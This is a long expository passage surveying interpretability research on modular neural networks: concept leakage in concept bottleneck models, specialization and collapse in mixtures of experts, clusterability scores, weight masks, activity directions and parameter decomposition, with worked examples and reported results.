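In early evidence of the problem, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of an input influence each predicted concept and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the first network was trained on its concepts without any information about the final task. Joint training, which rewards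 the first network for passing on whatever helps with the final answer, is therefore not the only cause.

Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and anyone using the true values could only guess. The second network still got 69% right. The output for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it varies from one digit to another even when none of them is a 4.

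Rounding the outputs to yes or no removes most of this information, but not always all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still capture a good deal about the images. Rounding can also reduce accuracy a lot if the list of concepts lacks something the task needs.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not detect leakage, as the bird example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information, I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ the predicted value and y the final label, their score for leakage about the task is

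CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

averaged over the concepts. H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the bird example with equal numbers of each species, H(y) is one bit, the true concept provides none of it and the predicted value provides all of it, so the score is 1. A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

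Parisini and colleagues compared two systems trained on computer-generated images of shapes. Both predicted every concept and every final answer correctly. When the experimenters supplied the true concepts, one system lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in the weight on the concepts (λ = 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second). Across eight versions of their datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and this kind of accuracy drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is informative but does not replace testing a system with the true concepts.

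They found four main causes of leakage: too little weight on the concepts during training, concept values that can carry more detail than the concepts themselves, a second network that is too simple for the task, and an incomplete list of concepts. Increasing the weight reduced leakage in the ordinary systems but never eliminated it. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, leaked by design. On the bird photographs, earlier researchers had removed up to 90% of such a model's concepts with almost no effect on its accuracy, which suggests that the concepts' names explain little of how it identifies birds.

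Other work supports the diagnosis. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to classify a person as male. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the usual training objective, which requires only that the concept be predictable from its representation, so the representation can contain other information as well. The paper proposes also requiring that the representation be predictable from the concept, which discourages extra content.

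A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores from a single training run of each of four designs: 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a model that represents concepts as probability distributions, and 0.002 for a fourth design. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts contain little extra information, but they also don't explain the answer. An engineer needs to check both that the concepts contain no extra information and that changing them changes the answer in the right way.

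### Is some leakage acceptable?

Parisini and colleagues advise developers to check first whether the true concepts are enough to predict the answer. If the concepts are not enough and nobody can supply more, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based approach with that data. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that concept lists are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and people rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need. Forbidding leakage would then make most concept-based models too inaccurate to use.

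Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A second model, which had 500 extra units with no assigned meaning, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its training included a penalty for wrong answers when it received the true concepts. Correcting the concepts reliably improved this model's answers but barely changed those of a similar model trained without the penalty. On average, the two models also shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species.

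These results show that leakage need not prevent people from correcting a model through its concepts, but they are weaker evidence that the model is interpretable. About 26 percentage points of accuracy depend on units that nobody has named, so an investigator who finds all 22 concepts correct and the species wrong still can't tell what went wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either, and it makes more mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer the more accurate model, especially if the extra information stays in separate units, where people can at least see that the list is missing something. But they still don't know what the missing concepts are, and for a poorly understood task these may be the ones that matter most.

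## Can a network learn a sensible division of labour by itself?

Named modules and lists of concepts both need a person who already knows how to divide the task. The alternative is to give a network several modules and let training divide the task among them. Most such experiments use a mixture of experts, which consists of several subnetworks, the experts, and a small network called the gate (or router). For each input, the gate assigns each expert a weight that determines how much it contributes to the answer.

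### Two tasks and three experts

Jacobs and Jordan tried this on the "what" and "where" tasks, on which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto had tried an earlier version of the design. The network reports either shape or position at any one time, and a signal indicates which. Each expert receives this signal and the image on the retina, while the gate receives only the signal. The first expert has 36 hidden units, the second has 18, and the third has none, so its inputs connect directly to its nine outputs.

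Every time, the expert without hidden units learned the "where" task and one of the larger experts learned the "what" task. Training could also have succeeded in at least two other ways. One larger expert could have learned both tasks, with no division of labour, or the two larger experts could have learned one task each.

An expert without hidden units can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. That is enough for "where" on these images, but shape is harder, because the cells that a shape lights up change with its position. The simplest expert probably always took "where" because it learned the task faster than the larger ones, so the gate gave it more weight. Training can correct its single layer of weights directly from the errors, while a larger expert also has to develop useful hidden units. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture*,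 a later paper on the same design, also suggests that networks tend to learn the tasks that suit their structure.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that a network can discover subtasks by itself. The gate's only input is the name of the question, "what" or "where", so that is the only division it can learn. People had already identified the two subtasks, and training only matched them to experts.

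Jacobs and Jordan left more for the network to work out in a second experiment, in which a simulated robot arm moved payloads of different masses. The gate received each payload's identity but not its mass. The system still learned to use different experts for light, medium and heavy payloads, a grouping that makes sense to a person but that nobody had specified. It also learned faster than a single network.

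### What the error function rewards

Suppose the right answer is d, expert i outputs oᵢ, and the gate gives that expert the weight pᵢ. The gate computes a score xᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

The most obvious error function, or loss, compares the right answer with the blend of all the outputs:

E = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, argued that this loss makes experts cooperate when they should specialize. They proposed judging each expert separately:

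E = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

The two losses change the experts' outputs differently in a step of gradient descent. Suppose the target d is 1 and two experts, each with a weight of ½, output 0.8 and 0.2, so the blend is 0.5. Under the blended loss, the slope for each expert's output is −2pᵢ(d − Σ pⱼoⱼ) = −0.5, so training pushes both outputs up equally. Under the separate loss, the slope is −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ), which depends on the expert's own error and is −0.2 for the first expert and −0.8 for the second.

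The blended loss also makes each expert's training depend on the other experts' outputs. If the second expert's output were 1.4, the blend would be 1.1, and training would push the first expert down from 0.8, away from the right answer. Outputs of 1.4 and 0.6 would give a blended loss of zero even though neither is right, so someone who inspected either expert alone would find a fault that the system as a whole doesn't have.

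But the separate loss pushes the worse expert four times as hard as the better one, which does little to make them specialize. Jacobs and colleagues therefore preferred a third loss. It treats the gate as choosing one expert at random, with probabilities pᵢ, and treats the right answer as that expert's output plus random noise of typical size σ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, leaving out a constant:

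E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−(d − oᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The slope for each output is −hᵢ(d − oᵢ)/σ², where hᵢ is the expert's share of that sum. An expert whose output is close to the right answer gets a larger share and therefore more of the training.

How much more depends on σ. Jacobs and colleagues in effect set σ to 1, while Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used 0.25. In the example, the upward pushes are:

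| Loss | Expert at 0.8 | Expert at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Log-likelihood, σ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Log-likelihood, σ = 0.25 | 3.17 | 0.10 |

At σ = 1 the worse expert still gets the stronger push, because errors of 0.2 and 0.8 are both small compared with the assumed noise. At σ = 0.25 the push on the better expert is about 30 times as strong as the push on the worse one. Under all these losses, the same training step also raises the gate's score for the better expert.

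Jacobs and colleagues tested their preferred loss on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and different experts came to handle different pairs. The mixtures were as accurate as ordinary networks and needed about half as many passes through the data. They had four or eight experts, but in every run all but two or three ended up with a weight of practically zero. That did no harm here, since two or three experts were enough for the task.

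Nowlan and Hinton used ten vowels and varied the gate's input. When the gate received only the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another 87% of the children, while several shared the women. A person can make sense of either division, but the designers' choice of input largely determined which one emerged.

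### A readable division that training missed

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021) ask whether such divisions help with debugging. They call a network interpretable if a person can attribute an error to the gate or a particular expert. This is possible if, for example, the gate sends each class of input to one expert.

Krishnamurthy and Watkins began with points on a plane that form six clusters, one for each class. The experts and the gate were as simple as possible, with no hidden units. A network with two experts divided the task cleanly. The gate split the plane along a straight line, and each expert learned the classes on its own side. Of the four training methods they tried, only the blended loss consistently produced a readable division. The argument for separate losses implies the opposite, so coupling between experts can't be the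 only thing that matters.

They used the blended loss for the rest of their experiments. On about 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with five experts was accurate, but the gate used only three of them and sent most images to one. The gate divided some digits, such as 7 and 9, between two experts. They then combined six kinds of clothing with the digits 4 to 9, expecting the gate to at least separate clothes from digits. Instead, one expert handled both sandals and 4s, and another also handled a mix of clothes and digits.

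The lack of a readable division could mean that such a division takes longer to learn, that it causes more errors, or that joint training of the gate and experts fails to find it. To test the first two explanations, Krishnamurthy and Watkins divided the digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, 2 and 5, or 7 and 8, and trained each expert on one pair. They froze these experts and trained a gate to choose between them, which it learned to do correctly. Then they froze the gate, discarded the experts and trained new ones under it. For comparison, they also trained new experts under a frozen gate from ordinary joint training.

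The gate with the readable division had the lower error on both datasets, and on the digits its experts also learned faster. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, report these averages over five runs:

| Data | Test error, gate from joint training | Test error, gate from chosen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 12% | 8% |
| Digits and clothing | 15% | 10% |

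So a better division existed and the gate could represent it, but joint training had not found it. This is strong evidence against the idea that the network's own division was good for some obscure reason.

It is weaker evidence that readability itself reduces errors. The chosen pairs used all five experts, whereas the jointly trained gate used three. The experts were very small networks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra capacity. Testing an equally even division that mixed the digits up would have separated the two explanations.

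The pairs are also only partly readable. No natural category contains 7 and 8 but no other digit, and the gate learned several other pairings just as well. A person can still use the division to trace errors, because each digit has one expert. If the system labels a 7 as an 8, the gate probably chose the right expert, which then misclassified the digit. If the label is 3, the gate probably sent the 7 to the wrong expert.

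### How one expert takes over

Krishnamurthy and Watkins suspected that some experts learn early and receive most of the training examples, leaving too few for the others. They trained two experts on the six clusters and gave one a higher learning rate. Over ten runs, the faster expert received more of the examples throughout training, which confirms that a difference in learning speed can produce an uneven division. In the digit experiments, however, all the experts had the same design, so any early lead must have come from their random starting weights.

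*Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, 2013) describes the same process. The experts that do best on the first few examples get larger gate weights, so they receive more training, improve further and get even larger weights. If the gate ends up sending every input to one expert, which is called collapse, the system is no more modular than a single network.

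A neglected expert is slow to recover even if it would now be useful. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out why. Let p be the gate's weight on the neglected one of two experts, and let a be its advantage, meaning how fast the loss would fall if weight moved to it. If a stays constant, their equations reduce to

dp/dt = 2a p²(1 − p)²

The weight is squared because a small weight slows the recovery in two ways. The expert hardly affects the output, so the gate's score for it gets only a small correction, and a given change in the score also changes a small weight very little. By this equation, an expert starting at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%, and an expert starting at 0.1% takes about nine times as long as one starting at 1%.

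Collapse can be temporary. Xu and colleagues proved that every expert's weight eventually settles above zero in a simplified model where the experts keep learning and share one target. But the collapse can last a long time, and engineers may stop training before it ends.

Eigen and colleagues used a rule to keep any expert from taking over early in training. The gate could not use an expert for the next example if that expert's total weight so far exceeded the average by more than a set margin. They removed the rule for a final round of training. Their network had two layers of four experts each and classified handwritten digits shifted by up to four pixels in each direction. The first layer's experts divided the images by the digit's position, and the second layer's experts divided them by which digit it was.

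This is better evidence of discovery than the original "what" and "where" experiment, because the experimenters gave neither gate any indication that position mattered. But they had added the shifts themselves, so they knew what to look for. When they trained a similar network on speech sounds, each combination of experts handled a distinct set of sounds, but the sets were harder to interpret. The digit network's clearer division of labour didn't make it more accurate. Its largest version had an error of 1.42%, compared with 1.30% for an ordinary network of the same size.

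### When the right division is known

Researchers can argue about which division is right for digits. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* by generating data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the number of a rule, c. The right answer is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, where α_c and β_c are the multipliers for rule c. There are as many modules as rules, and ideally each module learns a different rule.

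They compared four kinds of network. The first is monolithic. In the second, each module receives the whole example and outputs both an answer and a confidence, which determines the weight of its answer. In the third, the weights depend only on the rule number, so the values of x₁ and x₂ cannot interfere with the gating. In the fourth, the experimenters assign one module to each rule.

Their measures distinguish collapse from poor specialization. With R rules, one measure of collapse is 1 − R × (the share of work done by the least used module). One measure of specialization is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between the rule and the module. Both run from 0, the best score, to 1. For four equally common rules they work out as follows:

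| Assignment | Collapse | Lack of specialization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module does a quarter of the work on every rule | 0 | 1 |

An even workload, as in the last row, says nothing about whether the modules specialize.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The networks with the ideal assignment usually did best. Those that had to learn the whole assignment generally beat the monolithic networks, but often only by a small margin. Collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules increased, and the ideal assignment helped most when there were many rules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better.

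Basing the weights on the rule number alone helped, but those networks still fell well short of the ideal. The gate in the "what" and "where" experiment worked from the same kind of information and found the right assignment every time, possibly because Jacobs and Jordan had only two tasks and gave their experts different structures, one of which suited "where". Modules with the same structure differ at first only in their random weights, so nothing favours one assignment over another.

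All of these networks could have represented the ideal assignment, so the failure was in training. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each network, and careful tuning might narrow the gap. Their measures of specialization require a list of the true rules. No such list exists for a poorly understood task, so an engineer could detect an unused module but not measure how well the others match the task's real parts.

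### Does it help to keep every expert busy?

Engineers now usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts. When Krishnamurthy and Watkins tried one on the digits, the gate used all five experts more evenly, but it still split the 7s between different experts, and the 2s as well.

Other networks have divided their work more neatly. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), a balancing penalty prevented collapse on an image classification task. Most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts contributed to many. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports modules that respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles, although nobody assigned those categories to them.

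Readable divisions had an advantage on the digits, but they do not improve accuracy on every task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained networks with 20 experts on photographs of 100 kinds of object. A balancing penalty made the choice of expert follow the class much more closely, raising the mutual information between the two from 1.0 to 4.2 bits, close to the maximum of 4.3. But it also raised the error from 46.0% to 48.3%. A different penalty, which encourages the gate to send similar images to the same expert, raised the mutual information only to 1.4 bits but lowered the error to 45.7%.

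Collapse also remains a problem. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) describes a system with four experts for signals that switch between chaotic, oscillating and noisy stretches. Although the boundaries between stretches were clear and the experimenters supervised the gate early in training, the gate still sent most of the data to one expert.

A system can use several experts without any of them specializing. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) compares a jointly trained gate with a method that allocates the data by a separate procedure. The jointly trained network had the lower loss in one comparison, 1.87 against 1.91, but its components worked well only as a blend. In another comparison, the blend had a loss of 1.85, while its best component, chosen in hindsight, had a loss of 2.12. A single module trained on all the data did better than that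 component, with a loss of 2.02. Jacobs and colleagues warned about this kind of cooperation, which here improved the predictions but left no component that a person could usefully study alone.

One response is to stop training the gate and the experts together. *Grouter* (2026) does this so that the experts can specialize under stable routing from the start. Krishnamurthy and Watkins did the same on a small scale by freezing the gate. This removes the race between experts, but someone or something still has to choose the division.

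The best division for the network may also differ from the one a person would choose. According to University of Toronto lecture notes on mixtures of experts, the aim is to group inputs so that one simple model can capture how the output depends on the input within each group, rather than to group similar inputs.

*Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) compares a division based on human categories with one the network learns itself. The network compresses sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, then redraws them. In one version, the researchers trained the gate to send each of the five categories to its own expert. In the other, the gate learned its own division, with penalties that encouraged even use of the experts and decisive choices between them. The learned division gave a lower error,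 about 15.7 with seven experts compared with 16.6 for the five human categories. The two extra experts may explain part of this difference, though the learned division also did better with most other numbers of experts.

The learned groups largely followed the categories, with a correlation of 0.80, but some groups crossed them. Such groups make sense for redrawing, since some people draw only a cat's face, and a simple cat face looks much like a human one. An expert could sensibly specialise in redrawing round faces of both kinds, but a person who knows only the five category names would have to look at its drawings to find that out.

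## Do ordinary networks already contain separate parts?

A mixture of experts has modules because its designers built them in. Training may also divide the work inside a monolithic network, and researchers could look for the parts afterwards. The parts they find depend on whether they define a part as a cluster of strongly connected units, a set of weights that does one job, a direction in the units' joint activity, or a component of the weights.

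### Clusters in the wiring

The score Q that Béna and Goodman used comes from Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, who study networks of all kinds. For any division into parts,

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

where e_c is the share of all connection weight that lies inside part c, and a_c is the share of all connection ends that belong to units in c. If someone paired up the ends at random, both ends of a connection would land in c with probability a_c², so Q measures how far a division beats chance. Suppose six units form two triangles, with one connection between them. Six of the seven connections lie inside a triangle and each triangle has half of the ends, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six units in one part gives a score of 0.

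*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses a different score, the normalized cut or n-cut. For each part, it divides the connection weight that leaves the part by the total weight attached to the part's units, then adds up the results:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving part c) / (weight attached to units in c)

Each triangle has seven connection ends, one of which leads outside the triangle, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A lower score means better separated parts.

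The experimenters trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on small images, then pruned them by removing weak connections until 90% of the weights were gone. An algorithm divided each network into four clusters. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered each shuffled version the same way. They also trained some networks with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training.

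| Training data | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Clothing | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Digits, with dropout | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing, with dropout | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs, with dropout | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the trained networks were more clustered than chance would explain, but the clusters were far from separate. With four parts, an n-cut of 2.00 means that on average half of the weight attached to a part leads outside it. In untrained networks, about 60% does. The paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". If the four parts had equal weight, an n-cut of 2.00 would give a Q of 0.25, a third of the maximum for four parts. In Béna and Goodman's toy task, specialization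 on two of the three measures began to rise only when Q reached 98% of its maximum.

Clusters are also poor evidence that a network has found sensible subproblems. The experimenters trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, a task with no natural subproblems. All ten networks that memorized the labels clustered better than their shuffled versions, with about the same n-cut as the networks trained on images of clothing. Networks that failed to learn random labels mostly clustered no better than their shuffled versions, so the clusters seem to come from learning in general.

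Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tried a task that does have natural parts. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. These networks were more clustered, relative to their own shuffles, than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it, but they were not more clustered in absolute terms. Filan and colleagues also examined large image classifiers that other researchers had trained, which were reliably more clustered than about 99 of 100 shuffles. Results were mixed for smaller convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

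The effect of dropout is surprising, since dropout should discourage a network from relying on any small group of units. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) offer an explanation in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They computed Q from how similarly units behave instead of how strongly they connect, and dropout raised this score too. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had turned off. A high score can therefore mean that a network has spare copies of units rather than parts that do different jobs.

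Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters have specific functions. They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They called a piece important if removing it harmed the network's performance, and coherent if its units responded to the same features of the input.

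The pieces were more coherent than random groups, though not with respect to the class labels. They were also disproportionately likely to be important, but not always more important on average. Both findings about importance can be true because the main test gives extra weight to extreme cases. It ranks each piece against its random groups, turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1 (low if the piece is important), and averages −log p. Chance gives about 0.98. If half the pieces are more important than all their random groups (p = 0.025) and half are less important than all of them (p = 0.975), the result is 1.86, although the pieces have ordinary importance on average. Clustering can therefore help an investigator decide where to look first, but it does not show what a cluster does.

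### Sets of weights that do one job

A more direct method is to choose a job and look for the weights that do it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and give every weight a switch. The switch for weight i is on with probability σ(lᵢ), where lᵢ is an adjustable number and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Every probability starts at 0.9. Gradient descent then adjusts the lᵢ so that the network does the chosen job, while a penalty proportional to the sum of the lᵢ pushes the switches off. After training, the weights whose switches have a probability above one half form the mask for that job.

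The switches can only keep or remove a weight. If they could also scale the weights, training the switches might build a new function instead of revealing an existing one. To find out what depends on the selected weights, the experimenters reverse the mask, removing those weights and keeping the rest.

Masks can test whether a network specializes, using different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses modules, applying the same weights whenever it needs the same function. In a network that had to add or multiply two numbers, masks showed some specialization. The two operations shared weights mostly in the input and output layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

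For reuse, they trained networks to output both a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A network could learn addition once and use it for both pairs. The results for a recurrent network, which works in steps and keeps a memory between them, were:

| Weights in use | Correct on a + b | Correct on c + d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
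| All except those selected for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Only those selected for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those selected for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation, but both parts do the same thing. The network learned addition twice, even when the experimenters presented one pair at a time and a single adder could have handled both pairs. A double dissociation between two parts therefore shows that they are separate, but it doesn't show that they do different things.

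Duplication also affects repairs. If both adders learned the same mistake, an engineer who corrected it in one would still have to correct it in the other, though the first correction would not damage the other sum.

Csordás and colleagues found similar results with written commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained a network on all the commands, then trained a mask on a set that included "jump" alone and combinations of other commands, such as "walk twice", but no combinations with "jump". The masked network did much worse on the missing combinations, and the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". If the network had one routine for "twice" and another for "jump", the mask should have kept both, so the network apparently used some weights only for particular combinations.

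They suggest that reuse is hard because a shared module has to receive inputs from several places and send its results to several places. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a signal also transform it, so gradient descent would have to find weights that deliver signals from different sources in the same form, which may be harder than learning the function again.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reached a more encouraging conclusion with a similar method in *Break It Down*. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images, each with two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn what the whole combination looks like.

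They trained a mask on a version of the task where only "inside" matters. Then they tested the selected weights, and the network without those weights, on two sets of examples. The odd image fails only the "inside" condition in the first set and only the "touching" condition in the second. If the network checks the conditions separately, the selected weights should do better on the first set and the remaining weights on the second. If it learned only the combination, neither should do better on one set than the other.

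The differences were generally in the direction separate checks would produce, both in image classifiers and in a small language model that judged whether subjects agreed with their verbs. But the separation was often incomplete. In one classifier trained on number and contact, a small set of weights checked for contact, while the check on number was more spread out. Three sets of results were also no stronger than those from networks with random weights. This comparison matters because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training, and a search through enough random weights may find some that happen to perform the task.

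The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lepori and colleagues tested for specialization, meaning whether two different steps of one task use different weights, and Csordás and colleagues also found some specialization. The negative results concern reuse. Lepori and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments never looked for a general "repeat" routine in the network that translates commands. But they did not test reuse themselves, for example by checking whether the weights for "inside" would still work under a different rule. Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary networks often separate different functions to some extent, and often learn the same function more than once.

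Both methods define a function by the answers it produces. Lange and colleagues show that defining it by the inputs it responds to gives different parts. They measured whether two units were activated by the same images and whether they changed the outputs in the same way, using four versions of each measure, in 249 small networks trained on digits. The clusters mostly agreed within each kind of measure, but clusters based on inputs had little in common with clusters based on outputs.

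This is a problem for anyone who names a part by what activates it. In the "what" and "where" network, units that respond to the left half of the retina would form a cluster based on inputs, but removing them could disrupt both answers. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing digits may have no meaningful modular solution, so the two kinds of cluster might agree better on other tasks.

### Directions in the activity

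Masks and clusters can miss parts that share all their units. Saha and colleagues test for such parts with three kinds of division. The strictest assigns whole units to each function. The next allows a rotation, so a part can be a set of directions in the units' joint activity as long as the directions are at right angles. The loosest allows a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the axes within a limit.

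They learn the map from examples of two tasks, so that one group of coordinates is enough to produce the answers to task A and another group is enough for task B. Then they run the network and set one group to zero at every time step. Let s_A and s_B be the falls in accuracy on the task that each removal targets, and k_A and k_B the falls on the task that it should spare. The double dissociation score is

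max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(k_A, k_B))

Suppose removing A's group lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and 10 on B, and removing B's group lowers it by 50 points on B and 5 on A. The score is the smaller targeted loss minus the larger collateral loss, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. It is high only if each removal lowers accuracy on its own task much more than on the other.

They compared networks that differ in the function each unit applies to its total input. Softplus is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows with positive ones, so a unit can be nearly silent throughout a task. Tanh runs from −1 to 1. For the two unrelated tasks mentioned earlier (reversing a direction and comparing two stimuli), the scores were:

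| Division | Tanh network | Softplus network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| General linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the softplus network, 74% of the units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, so even dividing the network by units worked. In the tanh network, only 30% did. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08, so a poor assignment was not the main problem.

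Saha and colleagues tested whether the learned maps were flexible enough to produce a separation that is not in the network. In other networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also scored low, as it should, when the second task was the first one with a delay added, because both tasks needed the same comparison. The best score was 0.05 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh.

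The motion and colour networks also show that finding a direction that predicts something does not establish that the network depends on it. A single direction accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion, but removing it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing 15 suitably chosen directions gave a clear dissociation.

These results strengthen the case against Amer and Maul's claim that functional modularity requires structural modularity, since none of the tested divisions of the tanh network's units came close to the linear map. The claim may still be true if the structure runs between directions instead of units, although Saha and colleagues tested this by removing activity, not by measuring connections. But an engineer couldn't see such a structure in a wiring diagram and would have to know the functions before looking for it, so the claim would no longer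 help them.

The paper reports similar separations between content and style in image classifiers, and between grammar and meaning in language models. This evidence is weaker because it shows which images or sentences lie close together in each group of coordinates, but not what breaks when a group is removed.

In all these searches, the experimenters first chose a function (addition, "inside" or motion) and then checked whether the network had a part for it. Lepori and colleagues list having to choose the function in advance as a limit of their method, and this limit applies equally to methods that use rotations and linear maps.

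### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's parts without first specifying their functions. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few components.

For a small example, take a layer that copies two units to two others. Its table of weights has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Suppose the units' activities are a + b and a − b, as in the earlier example where a carries shape and b position. The table is the sum of two others:

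| | Weights onto first output | Weights onto second output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Component 2 | ½, −½ | −½, ½ |

Component 1 averages the two inputs and sends the result, a, to both outputs. Component 2 takes half their difference, b, and sends b to one output and −b to the other. Together they copy the inputs exactly. No mask over the weights could separate them, because both components use all four weights, including the two where their contributions add up to zero.

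The data determine which split is best. Suppose each input carries only a or only b. When b is absent, component 2 does nothing and can be removed. The more obvious split, with one component for each unit's connection, needs both components for every input, because a appears in both units. A preference for using few components therefore leads to the split by signal without anyone having to name the signals.

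*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network again with only a fixed number of the most important ones. Training adjusts the components so that the second run gives the same output as the first, their sum stays close to the original weights, and each remains simple. The method assumes the unused components can be removed in any combination without much effect. This held approximately in the paper's small networks, but it may not hold in realistic ones. Gradient estimates of importance can also be inaccurate.

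*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for the same properties by removing random amounts of the components that seem unnecessary and checking that the output stays the same. It also uses less memory than the original method, in which every component is as large as the whole network, because it builds components from simple pieces that each read one direction of a layer's input and write one direction of its output.

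Removing components at random can miss a damaging combination. Suppose that, of 20 supposedly unnecessary components, ten each raise an output by 1 and ten each lower it by 1. Removing all 20 changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the output by about 2, but removing only the ten that raise it changes the output by 10. So the components do matter, but their effects cancel out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) address this by searching for the removals that do the most damage and training the components to withstand them.

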